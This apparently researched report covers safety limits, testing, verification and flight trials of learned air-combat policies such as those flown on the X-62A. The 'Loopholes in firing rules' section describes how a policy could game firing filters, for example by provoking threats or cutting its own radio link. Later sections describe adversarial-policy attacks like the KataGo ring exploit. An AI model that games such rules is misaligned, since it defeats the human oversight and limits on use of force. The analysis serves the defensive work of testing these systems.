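Terminating the engagement or asking the operator is the weapons equivalent of a backup controller, and it is simpler than any turn. Under heavy jamming, however, the aircraft cannot ask, so it can only terminate, and even that may be impossible once a missile is in flight. Holding fire also has a military drawback, and the directive states that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

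Three senior officials must verify the design before formal development begins, and three must approve the weapon before it enters service. In the first review, the officials check the design against the time and area requirement. In both reviews, they check that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The time and area requirement still applies under a waiver, but these officials no longer check that the design meets it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent.

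In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 wording.

### Loopholes in firing rules

A policy can follow a firing rule on every shot and still defeat the rule's purpose, which would be another form of specification gaming. As a hypothetical example, suppose training rewards kills, and a filter allows the policy to fire only when an opponent threatens it. The policy could then learn to put itself under threat so that it is allowed to fire.

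An invented example shows how strong that incentive can be. A kill earns 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. A policy that keeps its distance comes under threat in 20 per cent of fights. It wins 70 per cent of those and loses 30 per cent, for an average of $0.2\times(0.7-0.3)=0.08$ points per fight. A policy that crosses in front of its opponents comes under threat in 90 per cent of fights. Because it is in a worse position, it wins 60 per cent of those and loses 40 per cent, for an average of $0.9\times(0.6-0.4)=0.18$. Training would favour the provocative policy, although it loses 36 per cent of all fights and the cautious one loses 6 per cent. The filter would log no violations, because every shot followed a threat.

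Several other wordings invite the same thing:

- "Fire only at aircraft that have crossed the border." The policy can fly along the border as bait.
- "Fire without consent if the radio link fails." The policy can fly behind a mountain, or bank so that its own wing blocks the antenna.
- "Fire unless the operator objects within ten seconds." The policy can send several requests at once.

In each case, the policy can bring about the condition that lets it earn the reward. It cannot do this with a time window, because no manoeuvre changes the clock. It also cannot do this with an interlock that requires positive consent, except by influencing what the operator sees. A policy also cannot learn to lose its radio link if the simulated link never fails.

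Rewriting the rule only partly solves the problem. A rule such as "Fire only when threatened, and only if the aircraft has not closed on the opponent in the last minute" stops a direct approach, but the policy might learn to wait in the opponent's path. It is better to change the reward as well, for example by rewarding the safety of whatever the aircraft is protecting and giving no reward for kills. Engineers can also test for provocation directly by training a second policy without the reward for kills and comparing how often each comes under threat. A large difference would be a warning sign of provocation, even if neither policy ever broke the rule.

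The directive has a similar gap in its review requirements. It exempts from senior review any operator-supervised weapon that engages equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The exemption for defending crewed vehicles applies only to urgent or massed attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. As worded, it applies regardless of how the vehicle came to need defending.

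### Legal judgements and the Red Cross position

The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected. No sensor measures either quantity, and they have no common unit. A programmer could set a cap, such as no shot with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing someone on the ground. But shooting down a bomber on its way to a city might justify a greater risk, while shooting down an unarmed transport on its way home might not justify even a 1 per cent risk. So a filter can enforce the cap exactly and still permit an unlawful attack or prevent a lawful one.

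In its 2021 position on autonomous weapon systems, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends limiting the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, as well as the duration, geographical area and scale of use. It also recommends using them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and requiring human supervision with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

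Limits on duration and scale are easy to code, and limits on area are manageable if the navigation data are sound. Scale is perhaps the easiest, because a counter can lock the weapons after two shots, and an aircraft that carries only two missiles cannot fire a third. Limits on the type of target still depend on a classifier. A person has to establish beforehand that no civilians are present, and keep checking. These limits are meant to keep the situation close to the one the person judged when authorising the attack.

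### Whether bounded delegation can work

Supporters of bounded delegation hold that a commander can make the legal judgement in advance if the limits are narrow enough. The classifier example supports this view by showing that a limit a machine can check can make it much less likely to break one it cannot check. Suppose an area limit excludes 900 of the 980 objects that are not valid targets, perhaps because it covers a stretch of sea far from any airline route. The classifier then wrongly accepts 0.8 objects instead of 9.8, and the share of accepted objects that are not valid targets falls from 34 to 4 per cent. Militaries have also long accepted some delegation. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it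 deploys, though he would also welcome a law that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force.

Critics reply that the most important limits cannot be coded. Limits on area and time alone would not protect an airliner that diverts into the permitted area or a crew that tries to surrender before the time window closes. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate bill, told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for unlawful attacks on what the drones found later.

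The critics' argument is strongest over land, where civilians are numerous and circumstances change by the minute. It is weaker for air combat over open sea, where a commander mainly needs to rule out airliners and friendly aircraft. Even there, the commander's advance judgement is only as reliable as the forecast of who will be in the area, and it becomes less reliable the longer the aircraft is out of contact. A short time window therefore protects against late shots and limits how much the situation can change after the commander's approval.

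## Testing and proving that a policy stays inside its limits

A safety filter can fail, so a commander who authorises a fight in advance needs to know how often the policy itself would break its limits. Engineers can count violations over many test engagements, prove mathematically what the network will output, or train an opponent to force a violation, but each method has gaps that an enemy could exploit.

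### Counting clean engagements

Suppose a policy breaks the 500-foot limit with an unknown probability $p$ in each engagement, and the engagements are independent. The chance of $n$ clean engagements in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run, engineers can rule out every value of $p$ that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

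Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean fights, it gives the 1 per cent bound for the policy Lockheed entered in the AlphaDogfight final. To show a violation rate below 1 in 10,000, a policy needs about 30,000 clean engagements. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of fighting, or almost five years for one aircraft fighting ten hours a week.

A test plan can allow a few violations, but it then needs more engagements:

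| Violations seen | Upper bound on the rate | Engagements needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 |

A good policy can also fail this test. A policy with a true violation rate of 1 in 30,000 engagements, a third of the maximum allowed, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 30,000 engagements. To have a 90 per cent chance of finishing without a violation, a policy would need a true rate of about 1 in 300,000.

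The engagements must also be random draws from the conditions in which the policy will fight. If a few kinds of opponent cause violations regularly and the rest never do, thirty thousand fights against the same thirty opponents count as a sample of only thirty for predicting how the policy will behave against a new opponent. Up to 10 per cent of opponents could still be the kind that causes violations. Lockheed's 300 fights involved only three opponents, so by the same reasoning that share could be as high as 63 per cent.

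Simulation can easily provide enough engagements. Heron's policy flew 4 billion simulated fights in training, so another 30,000 would take little extra computing. But a simulator can't test the policy in conditions that nobody modelled. Suppose that in one real fight in 1,000 the radar swaps the tracks of two aircraft, and that the policy then breaks the limit half the time. The real violation rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, even if the policy flies a billion fights without a violation in a simulator that leaves out track swaps.

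Real flights include those conditions, but there are far too few of them to estimate the violation rate by counting violations. Learned policies controlled the X-62A on 21 flights in 2022 and 2023, and even if none had included a violation, that would only show a rate below 13 per cent per flight. Flights are more useful for checking the simulator, because each one yields thousands of comparisons between predicted and measured positions. In the separation example, a policy trained for errors with a spread of 40 feet broke the limit twelve times as often when the spread was 60 feet. A handful of flights could reveal that difference in spread even if no violations occurred.

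Retraining a policy restarts the count of test runs, because new weights make a different policy that isn't guaranteed to be safer than the old one. According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, DARPA's team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Engineers could repeat 30,000 simulated fights overnight after each change, but they could never fly a comparable number of real ones.

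If a team chooses a policy because it did best in a test, the policy may violate its limits more often than the test result suggests. Suppose the team tests 20 policies that each violate the limits in 1 in 10,000 engagements. Each policy has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 engagements without a violation, and the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. The team should therefore test its chosen policy again on fresh engagements before it quotes a rate.

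### Proving what a network will output

Formal verification covers every input in a region, including those that no test sampled. The engineer specifies a set of inputs, such as all distances between two values, and a set of acceptable outputs. A program then tries to prove that every input in the set produces an acceptable output. If that is false, the program may find a counterexample, which is a specific input that produces an unacceptable output.

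A toy network shows how this works. Its only input is the distance $d$ to the no-entry zone in kilometres, for an aircraft flying straight at the edge, and its output is a turn rate $\omega$ in degrees per second:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,3-d),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,d-1),\qquad \omega=4h_1+3h_2.$$

The barrier-function filter in the turning example required a turn rate of at least 5.5 degrees per second at 1,800 metres and set no minimum beyond 2,300 metres. An engineer might therefore want to prove that $\omega\ge5.5$ everywhere between those distances. The simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest values each unit in the network's first layer can take, use them to bound the next layer, and repeat this through to the output.

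| Distances (km) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.3 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 5.2 to 8.7 |
| 1.8 to 2.05 | 0.95 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.05 | 6.2 to 7.95 |
| 2.05 to 2.3 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 1.05 to 1.3 | 5.95 to 7.7 |

The lower bound in the first row, 5.2, is too low to prove that the policy meets the requirement. The true minimum is 6.7. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest $h_1$, at 2.3 kilometres, with the smallest $h_2$, at 1.8 kilometres. Splitting the region in two, a technique called branch and bound, tightens the bounds enough to show that both halves satisfy the requirement. Stronger tools also carry straight-line formulas through the layers instead of plain numbers, which preserves some of the connection between units.

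The standard test for these tools comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its decision rules were originally stored in a table of about two gigabytes. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network takes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and both speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

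A year later, in *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties the networks should have and tried to prove them. One is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching fast. Some proofs took days, and others never finished.

Verification tools have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The competition included 186 questions about whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each, satisfy given properties. Three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed only about two seconds. The answers were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the network violated the property in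 about a quarter of the questions.

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. The second-place tool, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those questions concerned small changes to the pixels of particular images. The same tool settled only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Lockheed's flying policies had a single hidden layer, so a tool could probably settle a question about one decision in a narrow range of situations. A wide range is harder because the tool may have to split it into many pieces. With ten slices per input, five inputs would give 100,000 pieces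 and fifteen would give a quadrillion, and Lockheed's policies had well over a dozen inputs. Good tools split only where they need to, but this growth still limits them.

Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Most of these errors came from a single unfinished tool with a bug in its output, and α,β-CROWN had one. The dangerous errors are false proofs, which the competition can penalise only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer questions, and the scores can't show whether all of them are sound. For a weapon, an engineer would want a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

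Rounding is another problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computer on an aircraft rounds every number. Lockheed's team found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. An engineer can allow for these differences in a single decision by proving a slightly stricter property, such as $\omega\ge5.6$. Sensor error needs a similar allowance on the inputs.

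### From one decision to a whole fight

Proving that each decision satisfies a property does not prove that the flight path is safe. Suppose a tool proves that the policy always commands a turn of at least 5.5 degrees per second when the aircraft is flying towards the zone. The policy could still turn left at one step and right at the next, and fly almost straight across the zone's edge.

Reachability analysis is one way to cover the whole path. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands that the network could give in them, and uses the equations of motion to bound the states that could follow. Repeating this gives a set for every later moment, and the path is safe if none of the sets touches the limit. Each step adds some slack, as in the toy network. If that slack widens the bounds by 1 per cent per decision, after three seconds at 50 decisions per second they are more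 than four times as wide as they should be.

The alternative is to find a safe set of states for the policy itself and prove that the policy's next action from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. The proof then doesn't require analyzing long paths.

Ladner and colleagues include two groups of such problems. The first has 12 questions about control tasks with two to six state variables, where the property must hold across the entire range of states. Three tools settled all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The second has 80 questions about the stability of a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Two tools settled all 80, and no other tool settled more than nine. This benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

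A dogfight has at least nine state variables, for the relative position and both velocities, and a proof has to allow for everything the opponent might do. An opponent pulling nine times the force of gravity can be 1,300 feet from its predicted position after three seconds. A proof that ignores the policy's own evasive turn can therefore guarantee 500 feet of separation over those three seconds only if the predicted miss distance is at least 1,800 feet. As with a shield, no proof can guarantee that separation indefinitely against a faster opponent without assuming something about how that opponent flies.

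The no-entry zone is a better candidate for proof. The opponent can't push the aircraft across the edge and can influence it only through what the policy observes. An engineer can therefore try to prove that the policy turns away from the edge whatever the opponent's position and velocity. Such a proof would cover anything an enemy could try, as long as the model of the aircraft is right and the navigation data are sound. The proof is difficult because so many inputs are free to vary, and the published results don't yet include an air combat policy of this kind.

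### Searching for failures

Where a proof is out of reach, engineers can look for violations directly. Random simulation is inefficient at this, because most random fights are uneventful. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as gusts, sensor errors and the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and tries to cause a failure in the most likely way. Its score for one simulated encounter is

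$$\sum_t\log p(w_t)\;-\;\begin{cases}0 & \text{if a violation occurs,}\\ \alpha+\beta\,d_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, $p(w_t)$ is its probability under normal conditions, and $d_{\min}$ is the closest distance between the two aircraft. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set a penalty for every encounter without a violation, and the penalty grows with $d_{\min}$. This guides the search towards near misses before it has found a violation. The sum of logarithms guides it towards violations with likely causes. A violation that takes a single one-in-1,000 sensor fault ranks above one that takes three separate one-in-100 gusts, which together have a probability of one in a million.

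In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. They looked for encounters in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method was significantly better than random simulation at finding such encounters and at finding likely ones.

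Including probability in the score suits civil aviation, where likely failures matter most, but an enemy pilot has no reason to prefer likely manoeuvres. Removing the probability term from the opponent's part of the score produces what researchers call an adversarial policy, an opponent that does whatever causes a violation.

Adversarial policies can beat much stronger players. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots that had learned to run past a blocker. The best adversary won 86 per cent of its games, mostly by collapsing on the ground in odd positions. The runner's training had not included an opponent like that, and it fell over without being touched.

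The best-known case is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo's network rates as safe until it is too late to prevent its capture.

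The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

Defences have helped less than one might expect. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three, each against newly trained attackers:

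- KataGo's developers had added examples of the losing positions to its training. A new attacker won 91 per cent of games.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. The next attacker won 81 per cent.
- They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design. An attacker won 78 per cent.

Some of these defences stopped the original attack. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, so the defended systems had learned to counter particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general.

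Go gives the defender several advantages that air combat lacks. Both players see the whole board, the simulated game is identical to the real one, and the program has time to search ahead. A fighter policy has noisy sensors and a fiftieth of a second to make each decision. But a fighter policy is harder to attack in one respect. The Go attackers played huge numbers of games against the exact network they were attacking, and an enemy air force would first need a copy of the policy. It might recover one from a crashed aircraft, steal one, or train a substitute and hope that the attack also works on the original, as attacks on one Go program worked on others.

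### When an enemy wants the violation

An enemy can gain from a violation even if it loses the fight. Using an uncrewed decoy to draw a fighter across a neutral border may be worth more to the enemy than shooting the fighter down, and so may using a manoeuvre to trick the policy into firing at an airliner. The KataGo attacker shows that the decoy wouldn't have to fly well.

Counting clean engagements can't reliably detect this danger. Suppose a policy always breaks its limit in one unusual crossing pass, and ordinary opponents produce that pass in one fight in a million. A test of 30,000 fights has a 97 per cent chance of missing it. The bound of 1 in 10,000 would be correct for those opponents, but an enemy who learns to set up the pass in half of all fights raises the violation rate to 50 per cent without any change to the policy. Every aircraft with the same frozen network has the same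 weakness, so the trick would keep working across the fleet.

A policy that faces an intelligent enemy has no single violation rate, because the enemy chooses the conditions. The rate that matters is the worst one that any feasible opponent could cause. If a search finds a successful attacker, the worst rate is at least as high as the rate that attacker causes. A proof can put an upper limit on the worst rate, or even show that it is zero. A failed search shows little unless engineers also report how much computing it used and how much the attacker was allowed to learn about the policy.

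The Go results suggest a minimum standard for such a search. The attacker's reward should count violations and ignore the outcome of the fight, because an opponent trained to win may never discover that it could cause more violations by losing. Engineers should train a fresh attacker from scratch after every round of retraining, since a policy's success against the old attacker is weak evidence that it will withstand a new one. It makes sense to run this search before any long statistical test, because a single reliable attack is enough to reject the policy and finding one may take far less work than 30,000 engagements.

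### Certification in 2026

Certification is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft design meets its safety requirements. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) listed the certification of learned collision avoidance among the field's open gaps. In April 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, Breaking Defense reported. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described the learned policies flown on the X-62A to The Air Current as "completely unproven robots". The aircraft could fly them anyway because its safety trips disconnect them near a limit.

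Existing software standards fit learned policies badly. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two bodies that write many aviation standards, attributes this to conventional certification's reliance on designs that people can understand and source code that engineers can trace to requirements. A trained network has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement such as "stay 500 feet away".

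The two organisations have worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft. The first issue would not cover a combat policy. It is limited to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. It also stops at assurance level C, while a policy that flies a fighter directly would normally need level A, the strictest level, which is for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Existing practice can allow a lower level for one of two independent components if the other meets the highest, so a policy behind a level A filter might need only level C. This would not apply if the policy and the filter relied on the same sensors, because they would not be independent.

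Work on the standard has been slow. The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The page also listed a separate study, due on 30 June 2027, of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning.

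The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further, though only in proposed rules and draft guidance. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, took comments until March, and had not published its responses by September. The proposed rules cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Unmanned Airspace reports that they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning will follow. In June 2026, EASA opened for comment a draft concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). Concept papers give guidance and have no legal force.

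None of this would directly certify a combat aircraft, because EASA regulates civil aviation and armed forces approve their own aircraft. Military authorities borrow heavily from civil standards, but no civil standard for reinforcement learning is finished yet.

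## What flight tests of learned pilots have shown

Learned policies have flown real fighters since December 2022, and officials have not reported any violations of safety limits. This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because human pilots and automatic systems protected the flights and the testers have released few numbers.

### The first flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme planned to test its policies on smaller aircraft before using a fighter. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme skipped that step and went straight to the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the Guardrails filter. In early December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL each flew its own software on the aircraft. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021.

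AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December, some using policies from its own programme on long-range combat. The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* reports more than 17 hours of flying time. Every opponent was simulated, so a policy could fly through one without a physical collision.

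The airspace boundaries were real, though, and AFRL states that the policies kept the aircraft inside them during the fights. This is the closest thing in the public record to a test of the no-entry zone. AFRL does not say how near any flight came to a boundary, or whether the policy turned the aircraft away by itself.

### Limits that the simulator lacked

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that the policies consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", and the team added structural limits before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

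This omission resembles the missing separation rule in AlphaDogfight. A simulated wing can carry any load unless somebody programs in the load at which it fails. A policy trained without that limit can learn to win with manoeuvres that would damage a real aircraft, such as rolling hard while pulling maximum g. The magazine does not say whether engineers added the limit as a penalty in training, a cap on commands, or both.

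Pilots found another problem in flight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes early tests in which the policy was too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot, as Heron's had been in AlphaDogfight. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Shield AI built this into training and reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. The company gives no formula, but a rule of this kind could be

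$$\text{closing speed}\;\le\;k\,(d-1000),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the other aircraft in feet. With $k=0.2$ per second, the aircraft could close at 400 feet per second from 3,000 feet away, at 200 from 2,000 feet, and not at all at 1,000. This is the condition that a barrier-function filter enforces, with $h=d-1000$. Used only in training, it changes what the policy learns but stops nothing in flight.

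The 1,000 feet in the example comes from Shield AI's criteria for "knock it off", the call pilots use to end a practice fight. The policy had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, twice the separation in the Air Force's training rules. Shield AI said it aimed for "near-zero" violations, which is a probabilistic limit, but it didn't give a number. It did publish numbers for winning, expecting the policy to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights it began on the offensive and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive.

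### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then flew nose-to-nose engagements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably their combined closing speed. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles per hour in a similar demonstration in May 2024, with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard. Two aircraft each flying head-on at 550 miles per hour would close at 1,100, which is near the reported figure.

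At 1,200 miles per hour the gap shrinks by 1,760 feet every second, so a closest distance of 2,000 feet is a demanding test of flying. It is a much weaker test of the separation limit, because the aircraft still had 1,500 feet to spare under the training rules and 1,000 feet under Shield AI's criterion. In the separation example, a policy that earned reward for closeness settled about 100 feet outside its limit. The real aircraft stayed much further apart, perhaps because of the reward, the starting positions or the human opponent. Officials have not explained the reason.

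The opposing pilot in a practice fight also follows the training rules, and could prevent a violation by turning away if the policy flew too close. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists non-cooperative adversaries among the things X-62A testing lacked.

Nobody fired a weapon either. Johns Hopkins APL developed simulated weapons models for the tests, and software calculated whether a shot would have hit. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) mentions code that restricts weapon use, but officials have published no test of it. The dogfights therefore provide no evidence on whether a policy with live missiles would stay within a permitted area, attack only a permitted class of target or obey an operator's refusal.

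### Four layers of protection

A violation in these flights would have had to get past four kinds of protection:

- **Training.** Rewards and constraints taught the policy to stay away from limits.
- **Monitoring software.** APL built a framework that connected each team's policy to the aircraft, and wrote the training rules and safety protocols into it.
- **Safety trips.** The X-62A's own automatic system watched more than 200 limits and could disconnect the policy.
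- **Safety pilots.** The people aboard could disconnect it themselves at any time.

APL's description does not make clear whether its software was a safety filter that could block commands or only warned the test team. If it only warned them, its protection depended on somebody reacting in time.

Engineers proved the X-62A's safety trips in the late 1990s, long before the policies were developed, and did not change them when they upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. A trip therefore has to act well before the limit, as any backup controller does. It also ends the policy's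 part in the fight, whereas a filter such as Guardrails lets the policy keep flying.

Gray said every test was rated "low risk", meaning no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight. He said the trips protected the aircraft very well. The rating therefore covers the whole aircraft, including the trips, and a team could give it to a flight even if it hardly trusted the policy.

The Air Force has not published the 200 limits. The Air Current says they are meant to keep the aircraft within its safe operating envelope, which suggests they cover quantities such as speed, attitude and load. The War Zone uses "safety trips" more broadly, to include code that helps avoid midair collisions. If that code belongs to the newer software, the old trips may not measure the distance to another aircraft.

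### What officials reported and withheld

Kohler writes that the test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron said that pilots never had to take control away from the software in the earlier flights either. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, went further and said in a DARPA video that "there were no violations of the training rules" in the campaign. Breaking Defense summarises this more loosely, saying that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

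Valpiani's statement is the most useful because it concerns the limits themselves. The statements about pilots could be true however many safety trips occurred, since a trip disconnects the policy without anyone touching a switch. But if Valpiani was referring to the Air Force's general training rules, a pass at 800 feet would have complied with them while breaking Shield AI's criterion.

In *AI and Test Pilot Duke It Out in Aerial Dogfight*, Valpiani explains that the programme chose dogfighting partly because its training rules supply benchmarks for measuring machine learning. The public has the verdict on those benchmarks, but DARPA and the Air Force have not published how many engagements they flew, how often a safety trip disconnected a policy, or how close the aircraft came to any limit. They also withheld who won, citing national security. Secrecy about tactics is understandable, but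 a count of safety trips would reveal little about them.

Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone in April 2024 that the company's software wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. A 99.9 per cent win rate with even one loss requires at least 1,000 engagements, or about 48 on each of 21 flights, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation. It also doesn't measure whether the policy kept to its limits.

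### How much 21 clean flights can show

Published accounts differ on whether the 21 reported test flights include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began. Kohler's account, which includes the dogfights, gives 21 test flights "in total". The War Zone reports 21 flights in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023 and then describes the dogfights, so its count fits either reading.

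According to the magazine, none of the 21 flights included a dogfight, and the number of other flights that did is unknown. According to Kohler, the 21 flights include the dogfights, but some of them had only simulated opponents. Either way, nobody outside the programme can calculate a violation rate for fights against a crewed aircraft.

The upper bound of about 13 per cent per flight assumes that all 21 flights were independent trials of the same system, and they were not. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights, and The War Zone describes nearly daily reprogramming. If the four teams from December 2022 had shared the flights equally, each would have flown about five, and five flights without a violation only show that the rate is below 45 per cent. Even those five flights would have used several versions of a team's software.

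A more fundamental difficulty is that a clean flight tests all the layers together. Suppose a reckless policy heads for a violation in one flight out of four, and the other layers stop all but one in a hundred of these. The chance of 21 flights without a violation is then

$$(1-0.25\times0.01)^{21}\approx0.95.$$

A perfect policy would be certain to produce a clean record, so the clean record barely distinguishes it from the reckless one. A record of interventions would distinguish them easily, because the reckless policy's chance of getting through 21 flights without needing any other layer is $0.75^{21}$, or about 0.2 per cent. If the programme's logs show that neither the trips nor the monitoring software ever had to act, they are far stronger evidence for the policies than anything DARPA has released.

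The flights show that a team can put unproven policies in a fighter, change them between flights and bring the aircraft back each time. Valpiani has presented the programme mainly as a way to learn how to develop and test machine learning safely.

### New tests on the X-62A

Later tests moved beyond dogfights. The table shows what their sponsors have published about limits, intervention and results.

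| Test | Limits named | Who or what could intervene | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur on the Gripen E, May–June 2025 | None | A safety pilot; the pilot also controlled firing | Three flights, no scores |
| Missile evasion on the X-62A, announced February 2026 | The aircraft's flight envelope | Safety pilots and safety trips | Over 100 test points, no success rate |
| Infrared intercepts on the X-62A, completed April 2026 | None | Safety pilots and safety trips | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
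| Safety rules on the X-62A, April 2026 | Limits set by the user | Safety pilots and safety trips | None |
| VENOM F-16s, from July 2026 | None | A pilot with a switch | Successful flights under AI control |

In the missile-evasion project Have Remy, Lockheed Martin software directly controlled the X-62A for the first time. The Aviationist reports that Test Pilot School students defined the scenario, which called for manoeuvres at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope. It therefore tests a structural limit better than a dogfight with wide passes does. A harder turn often improves the chance of escaping a missile, so the task pushes the policy towards the load at which a safety trip would disconnect it.

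Lockheed has not said that all of the more than 100 test points were free of violations. If they were, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 3 per cent per test point. Lockheed does report "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that the policy performed in the air much as it had in the simulator. The students also gave feedback on new algorithms that check for this match. These algorithms could help keep a policy within its limits, because a growing difference between predicted and actual flight is a warning that the margins learned in simulation may be too small.

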